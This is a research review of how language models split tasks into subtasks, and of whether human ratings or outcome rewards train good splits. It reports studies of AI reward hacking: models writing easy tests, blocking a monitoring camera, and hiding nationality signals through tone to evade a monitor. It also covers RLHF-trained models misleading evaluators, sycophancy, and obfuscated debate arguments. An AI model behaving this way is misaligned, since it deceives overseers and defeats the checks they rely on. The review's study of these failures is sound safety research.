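Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe a workflow in which developers test their changes to a split in this way. The developers worked at Ought, the organization behind Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. They had correct answers for a set of papers and improved the split in a loop:

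1. Write a simple program that splits the task into a few calls to a language model.
2. Run it on papers with known answers and score the results.
3. For each wrong answer, open the trace, a record of what went into and came out of every subtask, and find the step that failed.
4. Rewrite that step, for example by splitting it further, and run the program again.

One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The first program picked one paragraph of the paper as the most relevant and answered from that paragraph alone. It was right about whether there was a placebo in 71% of 48 cases, and it described the placebo correctly in 25% of 20 cases. The traces showed that all 14 classification errors came from the first step. In each case, the trial had used a placebo, but the program had not picked the paragraph that stated this most clearly.

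The developers then had the program check each paragraph for what it implied about a placebo and combine the results. To write the description, the program ranked the paragraphs and used several of them. On papers set aside for testing, accuracy rose to 98% for classification and 65% for description.

In a second task, the developers measured how much a weak step lowered accuracy. The program had to report how well patients in each group of a trial had kept to their treatment, and it was right 53% of the time. When the developers replaced the passages it had selected with the correct ones, accuracy rose to 77%. About half of the errors were therefore due to passage selection, and improving the answering step alone could not have removed them. The final program reached 70%, though an earlier change, adding a step that rechecked the selected paragraphs, had cut accuracy from 61% to 54%.

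The workflow improves the program without changing any model's weights. Reppert and colleagues did fine-tune a model to select paragraphs in one experiment, but this only trained it to solve a single subtask. The developers chose the subtasks and learned from the feedback themselves. They hoped that models would eventually find and rewrite weak steps. Until then, someone with programming skills and a set of correct answers has to repeat this work for each new kind of task.

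The traces also showed the developers where their own ideas about the split were wrong. In the placebo task, they had added a second line of reasoning, modelled on how they read papers. The program listed the groups in the trial and asked whether any of them looked like a placebo group. This added almost nothing to the improvement. Whenever the program found a likely placebo group, a further subtask concluded that patients might have been able to tell which group they were in, and the program marked the case as unclear. A search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94% of the trials correctly, though it described only 10% of the placebos. Someone judging the split from the list of subtasks would probably have thought the questions about trial groups were among its best features.

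## Do people prefer the splits that help them most?

If people could read two splits and tell which would help them more, developers could collect quick comparisons instead of expensive repairs. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of splits whose assistive value they had already measured from repairs. For each pair, they asked three programmers which split would lead to better repairs and took the majority's answer. The programmers did not repair anything themselves.

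| How the choice was made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People judging without doing the repair | 49.5% |
| Lower code complexity | 48.4% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 with examples from real repairs | 78.1% |

People did no better than chance at picking the splits that helped them most. Assistive value is a noisy measurement, but noise alone is unlikely to explain this, since GPT-4 predicted the same values much better. Majority voting should also have cancelled out some mistakes. If each programmer had been right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would have been right about 65% of the time.

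Wen and colleagues do not state the number of test pairs. The margin of error on the human score would be about 10 points either way with 100 pairs and about 18 with 30, so people may have had some ability that the test missed. GPT-4's advantage also didn't depend entirely on human feedback, since it was already 17 points ahead of people without any examples.

### Opinions after the repair

In the same study, Wen and colleagues asked people after each repair whether the split had helped them. People rated the learned splits substantially more helpful than the alternatives. This agrees with the repair results, so it is a more encouraging result for human judgement.

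Someone judging a split before debugging has to predict how the debugging will go, usually without knowing where the error is. The better split of the pirate program helped by isolating the test for impossible games, but a reader who hasn't found the error can't know that this will matter. After the repair, the person knows where they got stuck and which functions they had to reread.

The two results are not exact opposites, however. The ratings after repair were averages over many programs, while the test before repair asked about individual pairs, which are harder to judge. People may also have liked a split because they had just succeeded with it, whether or not it was the reason they succeeded.

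In ordinary rating collection, a rater typically reads two answers and picks one before using either. This matters less for jokes, since reading a joke is most of what anyone would do with it. But a rater comparing two ways to split a task has to guess how the work would go, because nobody has done it yet.

### A larger test with plans

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, ran a much larger test with step-by-step plans for answering questions. Each plan is a split in which the person is the solver: every step asks for a smaller answer, and the last step uses them to answer the question. The researchers had 126 people work on 300 questions, half of them school maths problems and half trivia questions that take several searches. Four language models wrote the plans, two for each question, from instructions alone. For each question, the procedure was:

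1. The person reads the two plans and picks the one they expect to help more, or marks a tie.
2. The system gives them one of the two plans at random, whichever they picked.
3. They follow the plan one step at a time, with a calculator for maths or a search tool for trivia, for up to 180 seconds.
4. The system records how long they took and whether their first answer was right.

About a third of the participants skipped the first step. In total, the study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to use a plan.

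Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would already know the answer the second time. A plan might therefore look good only because skilled people happened to get it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with a method from educational testing that estimates each person's skill and each item's difficulty together:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. If γ is 1, a person with a skill of 0.5 has a 73% chance of success when β is −0.5 and a 50% chance when β is 0.5. A similar formula covers the time taken for correct answers. The plan with the lower β counts as more helpful. Simpler measures, such as average accuracy, led to the same conclusions.

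The researchers then checked how often different signals picked the more helpful plan:

| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most people preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o expected to help people more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan a reward model scored higher (range for six models) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

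Random guessing would score 50%. Each column covers 150 questions, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way. People may have done slightly better than chance.

These scores probably understate how well people could tell which plan helped more, because only eight or nine people tried each plan. Suppose one plan leads 70% of people to the right answer and another leads 60%. With eight people using each, the better plan would score higher only about two-thirds of the time, counting ties as half, so even a perfect judge would sometimes disagree with the measured result.

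Another comparison avoids this problem. Since the system assigned plans at random, some people got the plan they had picked and others got the one they had rejected. Balepur and colleagues found few differences in accuracy or speed between the two groups. This also counts against the idea that different people need different plans and each person picks the one that suits them, because people should then have done better with the plan they picked.

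People may not have chosen very carefully, since their choice didn't affect which plan they got. The researchers did exclude seven people who failed attention checks, some of which offered a clearly wrong plan. The questions were also short, and the plans averaged about three steps, so people might be better or worse at judging splits of larger tasks.

The reward models had learned from general human preferences, not from these plans. Balepur and colleagues write that the models were better at predicting which plans people preferred than which plans helped them. This was true of all six models on trivia but only two on maths, where two others predicted both equally well and two were slightly better at predicting which plans helped.

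The reward models were worse at predicting which plan would help the GPT-4o agent. They gave the more helpful plan the higher score only 35% to 43% of the time, so a developer would have done better by choosing the plan with the lower score. On trivia, this may be because the models tended to give higher scores to plans with more steps, while the agent did better with fewer.

### What made a plan appealing

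Balepur and colleagues also tested whether simple features of the text could explain people's preferences. People preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. On trivia, they also favoured plans that repeated words from the question. On maths, they favoured plans that reused the same words, perhaps because a list such as "find x, find y" looks orderly.

These features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences and 37% to 58% in the models' preferences, but at most about 5% of the variation in which plans helped people. Shorter plans did help people on trivia, so their appeal wasn't always misleading. On maths, none of the features predicted which plan would help.

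For 129 of the 300 questions, most people preferred the less helpful plan. One of these questions is about a basketball player who scores 345 points in 15 games. In each game she makes four free throws, worth one point each, and five two-point shots. How many three-point shots does she average per game?

One plan works with the total of 345 points over 15 games. It subtracts 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-point shots, leaving 135 points. That makes 45 three-point shots, or 3 per game. The other plan first divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtracts 4 for free throws and 10 for two-point shots. That leaves 9 points, or 3 three-point shots. Most people preferred the plan that used totals, but only 30% of those who followed it got the right answer, while everyone who followed the other plan did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people chose the more familiar method.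 The larger numbers may have made mistakes more likely.

Some problems appeared only when people used a plan. One trivia question asked for the origin of the sport played by the Auckland Aces. People preferred a plan that looked this up in one search, but someone who tried that search got an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it succeeded. To pick the more helpful plan, a person comparing them would have had to predict how the search tool would behave.

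Checking that every step is correct would not have solved the problem either. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts in which people or the GPT-4o agent used some of the least helpful plans. In most of them, the person or agent made a mistake while carrying out a correct step. For example, one plan required counting the letters in "Jessica", and someone counted six instead of seven.

### Does using something make people better judges?

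The ratings after repair suggest that people can judge a split once they have worked with it. Studies of other kinds of help are less encouraging. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 programmers either no assistant or one of seven AI coding assistants. People with the chat version of CodeLlama-34b finished tasks about 23% faster than people with the chat version of the smaller CodeLlama-7b. But across the chat and autocomplete versions, people rated CodeLlama-34b lower, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 4.2 for CodeLlama-7b. Some complained that CodeLlama-34b was slow to respond or that its suggestions ignored the rest of their code.

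In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), 45 students learned difficult words using memory aids written by a model. When a student answered a flashcard correctly, the system sometimes asked which of two memory aids would help them learn the word better. The students' choices matched the aid that led to faster learning in only 41% of 59 cases. Their ratings of single memory aids agreed with learning speed in 51% of 73 cases. Most students would have had no way to tell how quickly they would have learned with the other aid.

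Using something may therefore help people judge it less than finding out how well it worked. *RLHS* (2025) offers some support for this. Evaluators judged an AI consultant's advice after seeing a simulated outcome, and training on these judgements served users better than training on immediate reactions. In the programming study, unit tests gave the repairers similar information about their own results, which may be why their later ratings were more reliable.

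*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) shows what can happen when people work with a program but have no reliable sign of whether it is correct. In the study, 36 people supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks. Each person got two correct programs, two with an obvious error that made the automatic checks fail, and two with a hidden error that the checks missed. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They then rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that the program met every requirement.

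People fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had results. Their success varied far more between tasks than their confidence did:

| Task | Hidden errors fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping class times | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Listing who attended each class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Finding each machine's current status | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Ordering a waiting list | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
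| Merging duplicate tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Adding up charges and refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed the error. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed everyone their results. People then fixed more of the hidden errors, but their confidence predicted their success no better than before.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people looked for errors beyond the required automatic check, but often in ways that could not have exposed the error. In the billing task, for example, the program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

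The study suggests that people's ratings of splits could be misleading, though it did not test splits. A list of generic checks could make someone feel they had examined a program thoroughly, even though they might have needed a single subtask about refunds to find the error. If they never learned that they had missed it, they could rate the generic list highly even after using it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *Confirmation bias*, where people researched GPT-4's answers online. One group also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check the answers, which resembles a split made for checking. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

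### What a success score leaves out

A success score can miss things that people reasonably care about. Someone might repair a program quickly without understanding why the repair worked, or follow a plan that leaves no room for their own approach. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* notes that a bizarre or offensive memory aid may still help students learn, so it trains its model on both students' opinions and how fast they learned.

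These studies only partly measured clarity. Wen and colleagues' repairers often mentioned clear logic in their critiques, but nobody scored it separately. Balepur and colleagues used a standard readability formula, and on trivia the plans that were harder to read helped people slightly more, perhaps because they were more specific. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, asked 73 experts to rate their preferences between pieces of code that differed in readability, comments, complexity or modularity (how the code is divided into parts). Their ratings are direct evidence of what programmers like in a split, but they do not show whether the preferred versions were easier to repair.

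*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines comparisons in which people saw both the code and the running program. It suggests that their choices also depended on how easy the code was to read and maintain, though it did not measure these qualities separately. Preferences between models were often close, and for 27 of 66 pairs a reliable test would need more than 300 judgements. If preferences between two decomposers were equally close, collecting enough comparisons might take more work than it first appears.

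In the memory-aid study, students' choices were a poor guide to how fast they learned, which is evidence against relying on preferences. That study covered only short-term recall of single words. Neither the programming study nor the plan study measured whether one split taught people more than another.

None of these studies measured how much control people felt they had. This could matter a great deal outside an experiment, where a plan that works well when followed may be of little use if most people dislike it and ignore it. Balepur and colleagues let people write their own plan but left those attempts out when deciding which of the two supplied plans helped more. They also accept that preferences matter, and warn that training only on measured helpfulness could become paternalistic.

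Asking people which qualities matter to them isn't enough. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people made 750 choices about when they would want help with writing. They said urgency mattered most, but their choices depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take and hardly at all on urgency.

Measuring usefulness can be affordable when a task has a success score. Balepur and colleagues spent about $4,000 on 4,388 attempts, though some participants received course credit instead of money. They suggest measuring results in selected cases and using experts or better-trained raters elsewhere. A few measured cases may help a lot, as the five pairs of splits did in the programming study.

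When a task has no success score, as with a policy report, developers may have only people's judgements to go on, but some questions may get more informative answers than others. In the oversight study, 16 people each fixed one hidden error and missed another. On average, they rated their checking almost a full point more thorough on the task where they fixed the error, so a change from someone's usual rating gave some information about whether they had fixed it, even though their confidence did not. But a decomposer trained to raise that rating might learn to make people feel thorough without helping them find errors.

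## What goes wrong when a model is trained to earn high ratings?

If someone picks the better-looking of two ways to split a task and it is less useful, they end up with one poor split. Training repeats that choice thousands of times and makes the model produce more of whatever raters prefer. If ratings partly reflect something other than usefulness, such as tidiness, the model learns that as well.

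### Why selection magnifies a weak link

Suppose a split's rating is the sum of its usefulness and its tidiness, which are unrelated and vary equally. The top-rated split out of many will be unusually useful and unusually tidy, to the same degree. Its rating therefore overstates its usefulness, and the gap grows as the developer picks from more splits.

A short calculation shows how much the strength of the link matters. Assume that ratings and usefulness are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and that any link between them is a straight line. If the rating picks the more useful of two splits with probability p, the correlation between ratings and usefulness is

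ρ = sin(π(p − 1/2))

A correlation of 1 is a perfect link and 0 is none. On average, the top-rated of 16 splits has a rating 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely values vary. Its usefulness is on average ρ × 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The accuracies below are those of three judges in the programming study:

| Judge | Accuracy on pairs | Implied correlation | Gain in rating | Gain in usefulness |
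|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with examples from real repairs | 78.1% | 0.77 | 1.77 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4 without examples | 66.7% | 0.50 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| People judging without doing the repair | 49.5% | −0.02 | 1.77 | about 0 |

Only the accuracies are measurements. The other columns are calculated from the assumption above, and the programming study did not test them. With the best judge, the chosen split would be better than about 91% of splits. With people's first impressions, the chosen split would get an excellent rating but be only average in quality.

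The calculation does not account for uncertainty in the accuracies. If people's true accuracy were 59.5%, the gain in usefulness would be about 0.5 instead of zero. Real ratings may also behave differently at the extremes, where selection matters most.

Accuracy on pairs may be a poor guide to a reward model's quality. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted between a sixth and a third of the preference labels used to train reward models. This halved the reward signal but hardly changed accuracy on pairs.

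The calculation's most important omission is harm that grows as training continues. More selection never lowers usefulness in the calculation as long as the correlation is positive. Real training can lower it, because the model isn't limited to a fixed set of splits and can move towards new ones that exploit the rating. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarizes earlier research in which true performance rose at first and then fell as training optimized more strongly against a reward model. A decomposer might first earn higher ratings by making its splits clearer, then, once it can't make them any clearer, by leaving out awkward special cases. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this, but also limits how much the model can improve.

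### Do ratings teach models to mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. The study is separate from their work on program repair.

In one reading comprehension task, the model received a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and once with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' replies.

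The other task was writing programs for coding contests. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for it, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 judges had three minutes per question and could look at the story. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, and they had ten minutes to assess each one and could run it on their own tests.

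| Training | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

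Correctness barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training and tested them slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the programming result.

Training for approval also left the model's wrong programs with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, which help people make repairs. In one example, the original program kept its main logic in a function called `check`, where people easily found the error. The trained model's version had no helper functions and passed every test people wrote for it, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original.

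### A challenge to the study

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, 2026) examined the study's code and found serious problems with the reading task. The code cut the stories to a few hundred tokens before the model read them. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples then lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given any of the story, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

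Fluri and colleagues repeated the training for the second row of the table with full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they trained the new model on stories with text missing, as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text largely explains why the original model could not learn to answer correctly, but the fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or other details of the set-up.

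The original researchers responded in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that training systems often cut off long inputs and that real raters don't have time to check long sources. They may be right, but this defense limits the finding to cases where the model or its judge can't see the evidence needed to settle the question.

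The critique weakens the programming result less, and that result is more relevant to task decomposition. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code with few functions. But the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human judgements for either task, so it is still unclear how often ordinary training misleads people this much.

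They do accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and there is other evidence for it. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a marketplace test set, it also increased all four kinds of poor language measured: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions linking preference data to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

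### Failures specific to splits

None of these studies trained a decomposer, so applying them to splits takes some guesswork. Three kinds of failure seem plausible.

The parts of a split task can each look right even when they don't fit together. Suppose one function in the pirate program numbers the chests from 0 and another numbers them from 1. Someone rating the functions separately could approve both, but the program would take coins from the wrong chests.

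A similar problem can arise even when no model is trained. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people argue for opposing answers to a question in front of a human judge. A dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims that together gave a false impression. To address this, Barnes and Christiano added a question about which answer the claims supported. A decomposer could similarly add a subtask about whether the parts fit together.

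The claim that ratings would push a trained decomposer towards this failure rests only on argument. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes a version of this argument about research by AI agents, saying that training leaves mainly the errors that reviewers tend to miss. It also points out that results can depend on one another as a group even when no two are related, so comparing the parts in pairs may not reveal the problem.

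A decomposer can also leave out a subtask that raters may not approve. For example, a policy report might depend on whether a forecast is trustworthy, but a rater may prefer a decomposition that omits this question because it has no clear answer. The reward that penalized "don't care" answers creates a similar incentive to avoid unwelcome questions.

Models do omit subtasks when they decompose a task. The prompted split of the gardening conversation, for example, had no subtask about the tutor's behaviour. There is also evidence that training can cause omission. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a model learned to write valid but easy tests for its own code and leave out the difficult cases. However, an AI judge rather than a human approved those tests, so the effect of human ratings on omission has been argued but not shown.

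The third possibility is that the model splits tasks into too many parts. A long list of neat subtasks can look thorough while giving people more to read and more results to combine. The nearest observed case involves answer length rather than splitting. Wen and colleagues cite a model that learned to write longer and worse answers because a reward model trained on votes from a question-and-answer site scored them higher.

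Balepur and colleagues' results suggest that whether a model learns to split tasks too much or too little depends on who does the rating. Their reward models tended to give higher scores to trivia plans with more steps, but people preferred plans with fewer. A decomposer trained directly on people's choices might therefore split too little. Training with automatic rewards can also produce needless subagents, so human ratings are not the only possible cause of over-splitting.

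### When no single part shows the flaw

Checking every subtask should catch a false statement, but it would catch an omission only if someone knew what to look for. Barnes and Christiano found that even false statements can escape this check when an argument has many parts, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know is not prime but have not managed to factor. A dishonest debater chooses some number X and argues:

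1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. It therefore has no prime factors.

At least one of the first two claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can then divide each range into smaller ranges, until there are thousands of claims and almost all are true. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is unusually hard. They use it to illustrate a method that also worked on ordinary physics questions:

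1. Start with an answer that may be false.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Argue that the claim is true and supports the answer.
4. Repeat with further claims.

If the answer is wrong, about half of the claims will be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which. Once the judge accepts enough of them, the debater can use the false ones to support almost anything. Each claim can also have a long supporting argument, with the error hidden somewhere in it.

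Random checks don't help much. If one step in 200 is wrong, someone who checks 20 steps has a 10% chance of finding it. Judging how likely each step is to be right doesn't help much either. If each of 30 independent steps is 99% likely to be right, the whole argument is right about 74% of the time. At 96% per step, that falls to 29%. Few judges could reliably tell 96% from 99% for a single step. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the debaters often differed by no more than that.

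They could not find a clear difference between these arguments and honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step. They thought the problem might limit iterated amplification as well as debate. If people rated 200 subtasks separately and one was wrong, the rater might miss the error, and even a low rating for that subtask would barely lower the average.

This problem has been observed in debates between people who were trying to mislead a judge. The idea that a decomposer could drift into it through training on ratings is an inference. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have since worked on a form of debate designed to avoid the problem. Their results are theoretical, and it is unclear how well the method would work with real models and judges.

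### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct safeguard is to score splits on measured repairs instead of opinions. But at half an hour each, 10,000 repairs would take 5,000 hours and cost $150,000 at the programming study's rate of pay. The developer also needs a reliable way to check the results, which many tasks lack.

Another safeguard is to let raters consult the source. The corrected reading experiment supports this, since the model learned to answer well only when both it and the reward model had the full story. Human raters also need enough time to read the source. The judges in the original study could read the story, but they had only three minutes, and a 5,000-token story takes about 15 minutes to read. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model's training.

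Recchia and colleagues found that more research can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. In another experiment, they had 192 people talk to a version of GPT-4 about difficult questions. Some first read its arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. A rater could similarly read the arguments against a split before approving it, though this would require more reading.

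Another option is to plant known errors, as in CriticGPT's training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a set of research papers while another team, also helped by agents, tries to find them. To train a decomposer, a developer could reward it only when people find the planted error. But someone has to keep making new errors, or the model may learn to expose only familiar ones.

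There is also some evidence that planted errors are a poor stand-in for natural ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. The detector scored close to 100%, where 50% is guessing, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the errors of the models trained for approval.

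### Rewarding each step separately

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model can gain from an early step that makes a later reward easier to get. A decomposer could leave out a difficult subtask because the finished report then looks cleaner, even if the rater slightly disliked the omission. Farquhar and colleagues designed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to remove this incentive. It trains each step on

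r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. Rewards that the model earns in later steps do not count. The training is short-sighted, but the overseer can look ahead.

Suppose a model first writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. These made-up scores show the difference:

| Tests | Approval of the tests | Later reward for the code | What ordinary training counts for the tests | What MONA counts for the tests |
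|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they make the second step easier. MONA removes this incentive, but it favours the thorough tests only if the overseer rewards thoroughness.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings:

| Task | What ordinary training led to | What MONA led to |
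|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code | Valid but easy tests, and code that did badly on better tests kept aside | Lower reward in training, but better code on those tests |
| Remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Hidden signals of nationality that influenced the decision | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes | Pushing in one box |

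The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps each. The third was a small simulated grid. In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the model learned to signal it through tone. It described one Welsh applicant's debts as very low compared with her income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same income and expenses left her with very little to spare.

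Heath confirmed the contrast in the camera task by analysing the released data. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. But MONA had a perfect overseer in those runs. When Heath replaced that overseer with a model that had learned from examples which actions to approve, the best version still did not cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That version had at most a few thousand training steps instead of about a million, so the low rate probably reflects too little training as well as an imperfect overseer.

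If MONA were applied to splits, a rater would estimate how useful each split will be, and the decomposer would not be trained on the final answer's rating. This could stop the decomposer from choosing subtasks that make the final answer easier to approve. It would not help with a split that merely looks good, because the model earns that rating in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not solve such cases and may prevent a model from learning good strategies that people cannot foresee. They do not recommend it for current systems.

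MONA also depends on the overseer's foresight, which people seemed to lack when they judged splits before using them. The camera experiments suggest that rough foresight can be enough, but when the overseer's foresight was very inaccurate, the model had to take more of its own later rewards into account to do the task well.

Rewarding measured repairs would avoid the need for foresight, but it would also make the reward depend on later results, which MONA prevents. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan task. They scored each rewritten application by the loan decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The model again learned to signal nationality, this time to influence the frozen copy. Similarly, a decomposer rewarded for repairs could learn to steer people towards quick patches that pass the tests without fixing the main error.

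A compromise would be to score new splits with a rank model like the one in the programming study. Farquhar and colleagues see a risk in letting a better forecaster make this judgement. In the loan task, a good forecaster might detect the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the cheating unknowingly. A rank model could likewise give high scores to splits that encourage quick patches, because past quick patches also raised the pass rate.

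## What changes when success on the task replaces human feedback?

A developer who can check final answers automatically can train a decomposer without human feedback on its splits. The decomposer writes subtasks, a solver works through them, and a program compares the result with the right answer. Training with this reward, called an outcome reward, makes the splits that led to right answers more likely.

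Training on repairs closely resembles training with an outcome reward, because assistive value also depends on results. The main difference is that with repairs, a split has to help a person do the work, while with an outcome reward it only has to help a model.

### A small decomposer for a large solver

Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, trained LLaMA 13B, a model with 13 billion weights, to write subquestions for a version of GPT-3.5 with 175 billion. Their system works in four steps:

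1. GPT-3.5 tries to answer the question by itself and writes out its reasoning.
2. The decomposer reads the question and this first attempt, then writes a list of subquestions.
3. GPT-3.5 answers the subquestions one by one.
4. GPT-3.5 answers the original question again, with the subquestions and their answers in view.

The decomposer reads the solver's first attempt, so it can respond to the solver's mistakes. In one algebra problem, GPT-3.5 confused a with a². The decomposer's subquestions explicitly asked for the value of a, and GPT-3.5 then solved the problem.

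Training had two stages. In the first, the decomposer learned by imitation from 7,000 questions with worked solutions. GPT-3.5 had turned each solution into subquestions after seeing one example, so the splits came from a model. In the second stage, the decomposer wrote its own subquestions, GPT-3.5 answered them with its weights frozen, and reinforcement learning adjusted the decomposer. The reward was the sum of five parts:

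| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| R₁, coverage | The number of distinct nouns and numbers in the subquestions, divided by the number in the question |
| R₂, consistency | For each subquestion, 1 point if the answer gives the quantity asked for, plus a score for how similar the subquestion and answer are |
| R₃, order | The share of the worked solution's operations that the solver carries out in the same order |
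| R₄, closeness | For each step of the worked solution, whether the solver's reasoning is closer to it than in the first attempt |
| R₅, correctness | 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0 |

R₄ penalizes a fall in similarity to a step of the worked solution more than it rewards a rise. The decomposer gains 0.8 if the similarity rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and loses 1.8 if it falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

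Strictly, only R₅ is an outcome reward. Juneja and colleagues added the other parts because a decomposer learns little if its only feedback is whether the final answer is right. But R₃ and R₄ require a worked solution for every training question, which is much more than an answer key.

The extra parts could also reward long lists of easy subquestions. R₂ adds up points over all the subquestions, so one more easy subquestion can earn almost 2 points, while a correct final answer earns 1. Juneja and colleagues do not report seeing such lists, and their penalty for drifting from the supervised model would have discouraged them.

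They tested the system on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and on seven topics from MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH column is a simple average of the topics:

| How GPT-3.5 answered | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no split | 19.3% | 41.6% |
| Subquestions from a prompted GPT-3.5 | 21.5% | 45.4% |
| Trained decomposer that did not see the first attempt | 23.3% | 53.2% |
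| Trained decomposer that saw the first attempt | 27.0% | 54.5% |

The small trained decomposer beat the much larger prompted one by 9 points on AQuA and between 5 and 6 points on MATH. It did worse only on geometry, and only slightly. However, it was trained on questions from the same two datasets. The comparisons also do not separate the effects of the two training stages, so some of the gain, perhaps most of it, could have come from imitation.

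The advantage was also smaller with a different solver. When LLaMA 13B answered the AQuA subquestions, it scored 22.0% with the trained decomposer and 20.4% with the prompted one. The decomposer was trained only with GPT-3.5, so it may have learned to write subquestions that suit GPT-3.5.

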